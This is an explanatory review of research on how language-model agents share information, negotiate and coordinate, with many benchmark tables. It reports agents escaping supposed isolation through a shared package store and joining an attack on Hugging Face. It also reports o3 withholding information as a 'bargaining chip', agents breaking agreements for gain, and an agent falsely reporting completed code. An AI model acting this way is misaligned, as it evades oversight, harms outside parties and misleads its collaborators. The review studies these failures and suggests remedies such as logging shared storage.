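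Two of the agents each had to report the product of two digit sums, but each was given only one of the two numbers to sum. One had 659838, whose digits add up to 39, and the other had 861298, whose digits add up to 34, so the correct answer was 1326. They could succeed only if each saved its own result and found the other's.

The researchers tested nine models. Another researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without access to the original system. Later experiments in both versions changed one feature at a time. The table shows how often both agents gave the right answer when they ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

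| Condition | Original | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage, with an instruction to check it again before answering | 49 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Shared storage, without that instruction | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Private storage, with the instruction | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Shared storage that already contained both halves, with the instruction | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The instruction to check again mattered because every agent that needed a partner's result looked at the storage at the start, when it was empty, and the result usually appeared one step later. Nearly all the agents with the instruction looked again after that and found it. None of the agents without the instruction did, and they also saved their own results less often.

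Claude Sonnet 5 and the three Gemini models in the study rarely or never used another agent's notes. They were able to, since Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the right answer in at least 48 of 50 runs when both halves were already there. Their agents failed mainly because they seldom saved anything for a partner to find. Overall, in 493 of the 501 runs where an agent saw another's entry in a list, an agent went on to read one.

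Agents can combine their work without forming any belief about each other. Abrahamsson and colleagues did not measure whether any agent saved a note for another agent's benefit. Some apparent coordination was accidental. In 17 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment, agents on the small model GPT-5 nano read a value that another agent had saved. In most of these runs, two agents had used the same name for their notes and one overwrote the other's. None of the 50 runs produced a correct joint answer.

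This kind of coordination is also fragile because an agent that reads a note doesn't learn whether anyone has read its own. The notes therefore don't provide the shared awareness that helped people in the market game. A shared purchasing record would work better for A and B if their instructions told them to record each decision and check the record again before ordering.

Agents that developers want to keep separate may find ways to communicate. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments noticed each other's activity in a shared store of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, about 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend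 treating any storage that agents share as a communication channel, giving different agents separate areas and logging who reads and writes what.

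## Tasks in which each agent holds part of the information

Agents that can talk do not need focal points, because one of them can announce its choice. But they still have to decide what to say, which depends on what they think their partners already know. Researchers study this by dividing the facts needed for a task among several agents and letting them discuss the task.

### Facts that count only together

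Suppose that A, B and a third agent, C, have to choose between two suppliers, Ash and Birch, and that every advantage counts equally.

| Agent | Advantages of Ash it knows | Advantages of Birch it knows | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low price, long guarantee | Fast delivery | Ash, 2 to 1 |
| B | Low price, long guarantee | Few defects | Ash, 2 to 1 |
| C | Low price, long guarantee | Free returns | Ash, 2 to 1 |
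| All three together | Low price, long guarantee | Fast delivery, few defects, free returns | Birch, 3 to 2 |

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The facts known to everyone favour the wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by combining what its members know separately. In this example, the suppliers tie if any private fact goes unshared.

If the agents begin by stating their preferences, they find that they all agree and seem to have nothing left to discuss. A has a reason to mention Birch's fast delivery only if it considers that the others may not know about it, so the curse of knowledge can keep A silent.

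People often fail at such tasks. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), groups in 65 studies discussed shared information much more than unique information, and were far less likely to find the right answer than groups with complete information. Psychologists call this preference the common-knowledge effect, although "common" here means only that everyone has the information. A facilitator can help a little. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups of people disclosed an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate without a facilitator, and 2.3 when a language model guided the whole group.

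### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of three or four agents. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. Everyone knows that West City and East Town are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also has one private fact:

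- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A fire has blocked the supply truck.

None of the four facts looks decisive alone, but the first two together rule out the bridge and the other two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

The researchers tested 15 models, each in groups of copies of itself. After discussion, agents chose the right answer 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The tasks generally offer at least three options, so 30.1% is about what agents would score by guessing. Discussion still raised the average, since every model had scored below 22% beforehand because the shared facts were misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts, while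 GPT-5 nano gained nothing from discussion. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

In three of the tasks, groups of people found the answer 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 23.3% for GPT-4.1. When given all the facts, GPT-4.1 did better than people, 73.3% to 60.4%, so its disadvantage was in the discussion.

### Why the facts stay hidden

Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider what others may know but have not said. To find out where discussions go wrong, they changed how two models exchanged information on 18 of the tasks:

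| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured discussion | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message automatically includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that they did not share them. A false assumption that everyone had the same information does not seem to fully explain why. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed, accuracy on three tasks rose only from 23.3% to 36.7%. Instructing them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still well below 73.3%.

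The instruction in the experiment's standard prompt to keep each message to one or two sentences may explain part of the silence, since it discourages agents from volunteering facts. It cannot be the whole explanation, because agents spoke often enough to mention a single private fact.

In the structured discussion, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. This lasts for two rounds. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Agents can do all this without knowing that their information differs. The request for an objection is probably important, since most private facts in these tasks count against the option that looks best at first. The method might work less well in tasks where they do not.

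The gains in the table may also be exaggerated. With ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark and GPT-4.1 about 34%, so the 18 tasks seem to have been unusually hard for both.

Simpler remedies had mixed results. Making one of four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Discussion helped less in larger groups. It improved GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though the larger groups were tested on only five tasks.

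Even agents that report their opinions can leave out information the others need. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. They learn nothing from each other's estimates but could settle the question by exchanging the types. In a test with 60 orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, and passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. A and B should therefore exchange both their preferences and the reasons for them.

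### Two halves of a maze

Agents that share facts can still fail to coordinate if they interpret those facts differently. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents copies of the same six-by-six maze, with about half the cells hidden on each copy. Together, the agents could see the whole maze. They had to agree on every move and could describe the maze however they liked.

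The researchers tested 32 models in three ways: alone with the full maze, alone with both half-maps, and paired with a copy of themselves. The score is the share of the shortest route that the agents completed, so 1 means they reached the goal. About half the models were nearly perfect with the full maze. About a third did clearly worse with two half-maps, so combining the maps is itself difficult for some models. Nearly all did worse when paired with a copy than when alone with both half-maps.

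In one failure, two copies of Grok 3 both used coordinates such as (1,2), but one meant row 1, column 2 and the other meant column 1, row 2. The difference didn't show at first because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same either way. The first agent could see a clear path at (1,2) but accepted its partner's report of a wall there. The agents had received every message, but they did not meet Lewis's condition that they reason alike.

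Better openings prevented such confusion. OpenAI's o3 began by labelling every cell it could see, stating that row 0 and column 0 were at the top left, and asking about particular hidden cells. GPT-4.1 mini explained some of its symbols but proposed no coordinates. Who spoke first also mattered when the two worked together:

| First speaker | Second speaker | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
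| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |

When GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a step or two ahead instead of first settling the whole map.

This suggested a remedy that Davidson and colleagues call relay inference, in which o3 writes the first message and a weaker model then takes over. A single message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models, although o3 had seen only half the maze and could not have supplied the route. The longer the weaker models had already talked, the less it helped to bring in o3. For agents from different companies, a fixed opening message that defines units, dates and product codes might give much of the same benefit more cheaply.

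In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) used the maze task to study agents that can exchange only very short messages. An agent could send either the move it preferred or a probability for each possible move. In theory, probabilities can convey much more, because two agents may prefer the same move with very different confidence. But the probabilities that language models stated were often no more useful than their preferred moves. Sending probabilities helped consistently only after the researchers corrected them so that, for example, moves with a stated probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time.

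### What makes an easy puzzle easy

Some models share information very well in simpler settings. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) divided information about a row of coloured shapes between two agents. One knew the shape at each position but no colours, while the other knew the colour of each shape but no positions. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved every puzzle, with as many as 20 pieces. They usually needed only two turns, in which each agent told the other everything it knew. GPT-4o solved every puzzle when it had all the information, but pairs of GPT-4o agents solved only 43.3% of five-piece puzzles without feedback on their progress.

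Alice and Bob have several advantages over the village leaders. The prompt tells each agent what its partner knows and lacks, so neither has to work this out. Each can also see that its own information is incomplete, whereas a leader who sees only the shared facts has an answer that looks satisfactory. Everything Alice and Bob know is relevant, and each can fit what they know into one short message.

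Even so, Cadet and colleagues had to change the prompt after some agents in early trials shared nothing. They suspected that these agents assumed their partner could see their actions, so they added a sentence saying that the partner would receive only the message. That assumption would be a very simple form of the curse of knowledge, and the added sentence removed one way for it to arise.

On HiddenBench, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower after discussion than when given all the facts, the widest gap of the 15 models. This suggests that GPT-5, which shared everything on AsymPuzl, does not do so in general, though the comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different reasoning settings.

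Chu and Shen tested the effect of message length more directly. One agent had a manual with a yes-or-no decision for each error code, and the other knew which code had come up. Messages could contain at most 64 tokens (words or parts of words). When the second agent first sent its code, Qwen3.5 models gave the right answer in all 100 cases. When the first agent instead sent as many entries as would fit, they were right in 74. But with a compact format, manuals of up to 64 entries fit into one message, and sending the code first no longer helped. An agent needs to know what its partner lacks, or be asked for it, only when it has too much information to send, as a purchasing agent with months of records would.

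Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, made the partner's knowledge uncertain. Two agents on opposite sides of a table had to put objects into the right bins. Each could reach only part of the table and had only some of the rules, and neither knew which rules the other had. The researchers trained small models for the game and varied whether they could ask for rules, volunteer them, or both. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with written reasoning:

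| What both agents could do | Success | With a program that checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and volunteer | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Ask, and answer when asked | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Volunteer only | 37.0% | 65.3% |

Agents that could only volunteer rules wasted many turns, since 79% of the rules they shared were redundant. Asking reduces this waste because an agent can tell which facts it lacks more easily than its partner can. Pairs did worst when one agent could only volunteer rules and the other shared them only on request, succeeding in only 41.0% of games even with the checking program.

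The same model without written reasoning succeeded in 84.7% of games even when the agents could not communicate. They tried different bins until one worked, and took about twice as many moves as necessary. Trial and error works in a game where players can move an object again, but A and B would pay for every wrong order.

More conversation does not always help. In *The Cost of Coordination*, pairs of GPT-4o agents solved fewer puzzles than single agents in a game where players work out the explanation for a strange situation by questioning a host. About 47% of the loss arose because the agents talked to each other and so asked the host fewer questions. In *SILO-BENCH* (2026), agents communicated actively but failed to combine what they had learned, and groups of more than 50 never solved the hardest tasks.

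### Whether silence shows a mistaken belief

An agent may also say nothing when it knows exactly what its partner needs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game in which uncertainty about the partner could hardly explain such silence. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds, starting with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Asking and sending are free, and a sender keeps its own copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, but only the agent that completes a task receives its revenue.

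The best strategy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is complete. A program that does this finishes 204 tasks on average. To find out why language models fell short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
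|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when the system made its requests but badly when it had to make them itself, so its main difficulty was asking. o3 showed the opposite pattern. It completed nearly all the possible tasks when the system answered every request, so it could ask and submit, but it completed only 15.2% when the system made the requests automatically.

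Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini withheld information. o3's private notes support this conclusion for that model. About 39% of them contained phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting its own tasks first, and one described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such phrases. Private notes may not reveal what caused a decision, but o3's output also nearly tripled when it received a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent, which also suggests that it had been withholding information.

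The evidence against o3-mini is much weaker. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases, and it still answered about three quarters of the automatic requests. Its submission rate changed more, falling from 95% of the tasks for which it had all four pieces in normal play to 61% with automatic requests. The many incoming messages may have distracted it from finishing tasks, which would be a failure of competence. The same may be partly true of GPT-5 mini, whose submission rate fell from 95% to 71%. It also gained more from explicit instructions to ask, send and submit (99%) than from the bonus (75%).

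Silence alone is poor evidence that an agent has a wrong belief about its partner. If A doesn't tell B about a price rise, A may assume that B knows, may not have thought about B, or may consider the news unimportant. A may also be overloaded or withholding the information. B can rule out some of these causes by asking. If A answers, it was willing to help, so its earlier silence probably came from one of the first three causes. If A reads the request and still says nothing, it is unlikely to believe that B already knows, and a developer should check A's workload and incentives before trying to improve its theory of mind.

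## Negotiating, dividing work and sharing resources

Agents can share the relevant facts and still fail to act together because they lack a joint plan. A and B might both know the prices, the delivery dates and each other's limits, then order parts that don't fit together because A had the metric version in mind and B the imperial one. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of joint plans helps distinguish the ways language-model agents fail when they negotiate or divide work.

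### What a joint plan requires

Bratman studies cooperation between a few people, such as two friends painting a house. As *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) summarises his view, the friends must each be committed to the joint activity, respond to each other's intentions and actions, and have plans for their own parts that fit together. If one wants red paint, the other wants blue, and neither will compromise, they are not cooperating in this sense, even if they end up painting the house together. Their plans can differ, though. If one cares only that the paint is red and the other only that it is cheap, a cheap red paint would suit both.

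*When Plans Collide*, from the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, divides joint planning by agents into three stages based on this account. Each stage requires different beliefs, which the machine part can illustrate:

| Stage | What has to happen | Beliefs that A needs |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Each agent learns what its partner wants and can do. | What B needs, and what B has not yet heard about A |
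| One shared plan | Both accept the same plan. | That B has accepted "metric halves", and that B believes A has accepted too |
| Parts that fit together | Each carries out its part. | That B will order, and that B is counting on A's order |

The beliefs in the second row could continue without end, like the generals' confirmations, and Bratman's full definition requires the participants' intentions to be common knowledge. A reliable chat makes common knowledge much easier to achieve, because both agents can see everything that either has said. But a chat record supplies mutual beliefs only about what was said. According to *Collaborating on Referring Expressions*, which models how two speakers settle what a phrase refers to, partners also need mutual beliefs about whether the current plan is good enough for the task.

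Partners also need to agree on when the plan is over. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) analyses a well-known version of joint intentions theory, in which an agent that believes the team has reached its goal tells the others at once. If A finds a complete machine part in the storeroom, it should tell B before B orders anything.

### Sharing a pool of resources

*When Plans Collide* tests the three stages with a negotiation game. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) fully describe what is evidently the same game in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*. Two agents buy from a common supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each has its own budget and private projects, such as one that turns three wood and two stone into 50 points. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then both choose their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests for any resource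 exceed the supply, both get nothing for that round. A game has four rounds.

The researchers varied how far the agents' goals conflicted. Suppose each agent could earn 100 points if it had the supply to itself. Together, the two could earn 200 points if their goals were fully compatible, but at most 100 at the highest level of conflict.

GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in all six possible pairings. The researchers kept only scenarios that every model had solved alone, in one attempt, when it could see both agents' projects. The puzzles themselves were therefore within the models' ability. These are averages over the six pairings:

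| Best joint total, as a share of the two separate maximums | Rounds in which agents asked for too much | Share of the best joint reward earned | Rounds with the best joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 68% | 31% |
| 80% | 15% | 78% | 55% |
| 100% | 7% | 89% | 71% |

Pairs reached the best result in at least one round of 81.7% of games, but they did not keep to it. When goals conflicted most, pairs of the same model earned 63% of the best joint reward with messages and 18% without them.

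Yao and colleagues found problems at every stage. In the first stage, agents described their own projects in only 55.7% of rounds. In 12.5% of rounds, agents asked for equal amounts of a shared resource, and about half of those rounds did not reach the best result. An equal split seems fair and requires no knowledge of what the partner is trying to build.

At the second stage, agents settled on plans too early. When an agent proposed what its partner should take, it typically did so in the first message, before either had learned anything about the other. In the first round of games with a fixed scenario, partners followed a fifth of these proposals exactly, and two in five of those led to a worse result than the pair could have had. Agents were also slow to revise a mediocre plan. They almost never repeated an allocation after asking for too much and earning nothing, but when they had earned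 something less than the best and the scenario stayed the same, they made exactly the same purchases again 29.2% of the time. They had a mutual belief about what the plan was but apparently never checked whether it was good enough.

At the third stage, agents agreed on a plan and then bought something else. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the transcripts, and it marked abandoned agreements in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds where the agents asked for too much. Sometimes the agent that had proposed the split worked out a new one in its private notes without mentioning its own proposal. In other cases, it noticed a purchase that would earn it more and chose that. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents fail to connect the resources to their earlier commitments. This fits the first kind of case well, but the second looks more like a decision to break the agreement.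 A commit protocol could prevent both kinds if the software compared both purchases with the agreement before letting either purchase take effect.

The labels agreed only moderately with human judgements, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the rates suggest that most failures to reach the best result begin before the third stage. About 48% of all rounds missed the best result. Even if every abandoned agreement led to a miss, abandonment would account for just over a third of these misses.

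Two different models sometimes did better together than two copies of either. When goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best joint reward, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Claude and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. The advantage mostly disappeared when goals were compatible. Copies may be more likely to choose the same resource at the same time, as in the silent games where agents had to make different choices.

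### Two agents and one program

Programmers who work on the same software face a similar problem, because one person's changes can break another's. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives two coding agents different features to add to the same program. For example, one agent might change how the program saves images while the other adds a backup function to the same code. The agents work on separate copies and can't see each other's changes, but they can send messages at any time, and each message appears in the partner's next prompt. At the end, software merges the two sets of changes and tests both features. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 real projects, and the researchers confirmed that the features in each task can work together.

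Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that had to write both features. On a smaller and evidently easier set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this drop is expected, since more agents mean more features that all have to work.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but having the message tool did not significantly raise their success rate. It did reduce conflicts, in which both agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. In one case, two agents carefully agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Their changes merged, but the program failed. Similarly, both agents in the maze used coordinates but interpreted them differently.

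Programming agents that stated a plan in their first message ran into conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for those that did not. But early proposals did harm in the resource game, possibly because an agent that announces "I will edit lines 50 to 80" is describing its own work, while one that proposes how much wood its partner should take is guessing what the partner needs.

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

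| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | Both agents said what they would add and where. One then wrote its code as though the other's did not exist. |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so. After the merge, the check was missing. |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer. |

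In the first row, an agent had a wrong expectation although its partner had told it the truth. To avoid this, the agent needed only to believe that its partner would do what it had said, which is a first-order belief and not a deeply nested one. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, because developers teach models to be wary of claims they cannot check, and an agent working on a separate copy cannot check its partner's reports. They have not tested this explanation. The 42% figure is also rough because it represents only 21 cases.

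In the second row, an agent also ended up with a false belief, this time because it trusted a partner's report that it could not check. Deeper reasoning about what the partner knew would probably not have exposed the error, because the partner may have believed the report too. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents paste the relevant code into their messages so that the recipient has something to check. At most about three quarters of the failures therefore involved a wrong belief about the partner's work, and many of those called for better evidence rather than better reasoning about what the other agent knew.

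The loss from working in pairs has persisted through at least one new generation of models. In September, *Relic* (2026) repeated the comparison on 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent succeeded in 26 and two agents in 13, again a loss of half. Two agents using Relic, a system for organising teams of agents, succeeded in 28, which is not clearly better than one agent but suggests that the right organisation can remove the loss without a new model. On the 469 tasks that *Relic* counts as usable, its pairs succeeded in 79.1%, compared with 59.1% for the best earlier system in which two agents worked as equals and 74.4% for the best with a leader. These systems may have run on different models, but a leader is a simple way to ensure that there is only one plan. Claude Opus 4.6 is older than the models tested on HopToM, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison with those models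 yet.

### Settling on a partner too early

In both of these experiments, each agent had only one possible partner. An agent that can choose between several has to give them work to find out what they are good at. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that had to pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two helpers. One helper answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agent did not know these figures, but before each choice it saw how often it had used each helper and how well each had done.

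A sensible agent would try both before favouring one. GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B instead settled on one helper within the first few rounds and stayed with it, often for the whole run. In many runs they had picked the weaker one. For comparison, Choi and colleagues used a classic rule called Upper Confidence Bound, which gives a bonus to options that it has seldom tried. In its standard form, after t rounds, it picks the helper with the highest score:

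```
score = correct answers / attempts + √(2 ln t / attempts)
```

Suppose that after ten rounds, one helper has answered six of eight questions correctly and another has answered one of two. The first has the better record, but its score is 0.75 + 0.76 = 1.51, while the second's is 0.50 + 1.52 = 2.02. The rule therefore selects the second helper again, because two attempts give little evidence of its accuracy.

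Settling early made little difference in this test, since an agent that used only the weaker helper could expect to lose five correct answers out of 50. The helpers were also hard to tell apart. An agent that tried each of them 25 times would still have about a one-in-five chance of seeing the weaker one do better. The agents' behaviour is worrying mainly because they did the same when more was at stake. In one experiment, four models answered difficult science questions and could each consult the others. GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 cases and rarely tried the other two.

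In another experiment, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held one passage of text, and answering a question required two of the ten passages. The useful passages moved to different agents from one question to the next, so an agent had no reason to always ask the same partner. The agents did so anyway, although they were instructed to balance trying new partners against using good ones. They performed worse than agents that picked partners at random.

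In MACE, the remedy Choi and colleagues propose, a small program rather than the language model chooses which partner an agent consults. The program predicts how useful each possible partner would be, based on how much the partner's last answer differed from the agent's own, how much it differed from everyone else's, how well the partner has done before, and how far the discussion has gone. It adds a bonus for uncertainty, as in the rule above, and picks the partner with the highest total. After each consultation, it adjusts its predictions according to whether the agent's answer was right and whether it had improved.

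Agents with MACE did better than those that chose partners themselves or at random. Choi and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that MACE's expected loss over T rounds grows no faster than √T log T. An agent that always picks the partner with the best record so far can lose an amount proportional to T, because one unlucky early result may make it avoid a good partner permanently. If the number of rounds rises a hundredfold, that agent's loss can also rise a hundredfold, while the bound on MACE's loss rises about tenfold, ignoring the logarithm.

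MACE needs feedback on which answers were correct, and a purchasing agent may not find out for weeks whether a supplier's agent gave good advice. But what MACE learned on one set of questions also helped on another set without feedback, so a developer could train it in advance.

This is a failure to plan for learning and has little to do with nested beliefs. The agents needed only to recognise how little they knew about a partner's ability, and they could see the number of attempts. o3's reluctance to ask questions in the persuasion game is a similar failure.

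### When agents already know what the partner wants

One way to measure how much harm wrong beliefs do is to correct them and see how much of the failure remains. Yao and colleagues did this by showing each agent its partner's projects before the conversation started. They used one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini, in 120 games:

| Measure | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
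| Rounds with a mistaken picture of the partner | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Share of the best joint reward earned | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Mediocre allocations that the pair repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Mistaken beliefs about the partner almost disappeared, but the pair recovered only 5.7 of the 20.4 percentage points of reward it had been missing. For this pairing, not knowing the partner's projects therefore explains a little over a quarter of the loss. The rest comes from planning and follow-through. Agents broke agreements about as often as before and became more likely to keep a mediocre plan, perhaps because seeing everything made an early plan look more reliable than it was. The test did not tell agents what their partners intended to do, so some of the remaining loss could still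 come from wrong beliefs about intentions.

Some joint tasks would stay hard even if each agent knew everything its partner knew, unlike the story tests, where a model needed little more than a record of who knew what. In *Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game* (Jeknić, 2025), two agents look for the best route through a set of places when each knows only part of the map information. People could not immediately find the best route even with their partner's knowledge, so the players have to build a solution gradually as they talk. The paper also presents an agent that plays the game well by combining a language model with ordinary software that tracks the state of the game and what the players have established between them.

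Accurate beliefs about a partner do not guarantee good bargaining either. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as the price, the colour and the warranty. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of what buyers who had this list wrote about the seller's priorities in their private reasoning was correct.

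Knowing the buyer's priorities did not raise the seller's average score. On a scale from 0 (the worst acceptable deal) to 1 (the ideal deal), sellers averaged 0.45 and buyers 0.65 when neither knew the other's priorities. When only the seller was informed, the seller's average fell to 0.40 and the buyer's rose to 0.72. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably is not. Informed sellers used what they knew to give buyers what they wanted, but did not ask for enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

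Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents, before every offer, to name something they would give up and something they wanted in return. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

The sellers' behaviour would be less of a problem for agents on the same side. When both parties knew each other's priorities, their combined score rose slightly, from 1.10 to 1.15. If A and B both work for the factory, it does not matter which of them gives way, but it matters a great deal if A is negotiating with a supplier's agent.

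All of these tests supplied first-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what the partner wants or knows. Cosentino and colleagues did not examine whether their agents considered what their own offers would reveal. This kind of second-order reasoning helped the simulated negotiators studied by de Weerd and colleagues. A seller that knows what the buyer wants but does not consider what the buyer inferred from its last concession may keep conceding to a buyer who has learned to wait.

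## Whether agents assume others know their permissions and safety limits

Agent A's spending limit is private information, like a negotiator's priorities, but it also determines what A can do. A partner that is wrong about the limit may plan around an order that A will never place.

### Four mistakes about one limit

Suppose A's half of the machine part costs 600 dollars and A may spend only 400. In the last row of the table, the manager has raised A's limit to 700.

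| What goes wrong | What the agents do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A assumes that B knows its limit. | A holds off without warning B, and B orders. | The factory has one useless half. |
| B assumes that A has the same permissions as B. | B may spend 1,000 dollars, so it counts on A's order and places its own. | The factory has one useless half. |
| A misjudges its own limit. | A promises to order, B orders, and the purchasing system rejects A's order. | The factory has one useless half. |
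| B knows the limit, but A does not know that B knows. | B has heard that A is now free to order. A doubts this and holds off. | B buys a useless half, or foresees A's doubt and holds off too. |

The first two mistakes often occur together, because the loss occurs only if A gives no warning and B doesn't ask. The second can also occur when B has the lower limit. B may then wrongly expect the system to block A too, and hold off while A orders alone.

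Talking does not correct the third mistake. If A tells B everything it believes and B confirms every word, they will share a false belief. For example, if A wrongly thinks that it cannot order a part, neither agent buys it and the factory goes without. The agents need to check with the system that enforces the limit.

In the fourth case, no agent has a false belief, but A lacks some knowledge about B. This does little harm when the limit blocks A, since A only sends B an unneeded warning. It matters when the limit doesn't block A, because A should order only if it thinks B is likely enough to order too.

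Only the first and fourth cases involve nested beliefs. In the other two, an agent is wrong about the limit itself, so a useless half in the warehouse is weak evidence that either agent misjudged what the other knew.

Agents can make the same mistakes about safety limits. Suppose the part needs a cleaning solvent that A's developer trained A not to buy. B runs on a different model that would buy the solvent, so B expects A to buy it too. The second and third mistakes seem especially likely with trained refusals, because neither agent can look them up.

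### The nearest thing to a direct test

Researchers do not appear to have published a direct test, which would give one agent a limit its partner doesn't know about and record whether the agent mentions it before they agree on a plan. The household tasks of Juneja and colleagues come closest. In all 300 tasks, agents have to stay out of certain rooms, and each learns of its own bans through private instructions. Agents can send few messages, so they have to choose what to mention.

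In one task, three agents could each send one message. The first knew that a picture frame belonged in cabinet 43 in the kitchen, but it could not enter the kitchen and so depended on the others. It spent fifteen turns on other jobs. Meanwhile, the second agent guessed that the frame belonged in cabinet 40 and sent the third there. The first agent passed on the right number only when the episode was about to end.

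In another task, an agent twice asked its partner to put a bowl on a kitchen counter. After the second request, the partner replied that it could not enter the kitchen. Juneja and colleagues blame the agent that asked because, they say, the ban was visible in the agents' shared context. If so, the agent had the information and failed to use it, which is not one of the four mistakes. But the benchmark generally makes bans private. If this one was private too, the first request was reasonable, and the partner should have mentioned the ban earlier.

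The researchers examined 40 failures and found seven in which an agent told its partner a crucial fact too late. They give no separate figure for ignored bans and did not measure whether agents disclosed bans before planning. Every task had to pass a preliminary trial with full information, which made the agents' limits public. But the trial also revealed targets and object locations, so the effect of revealing the bans alone is unknown.

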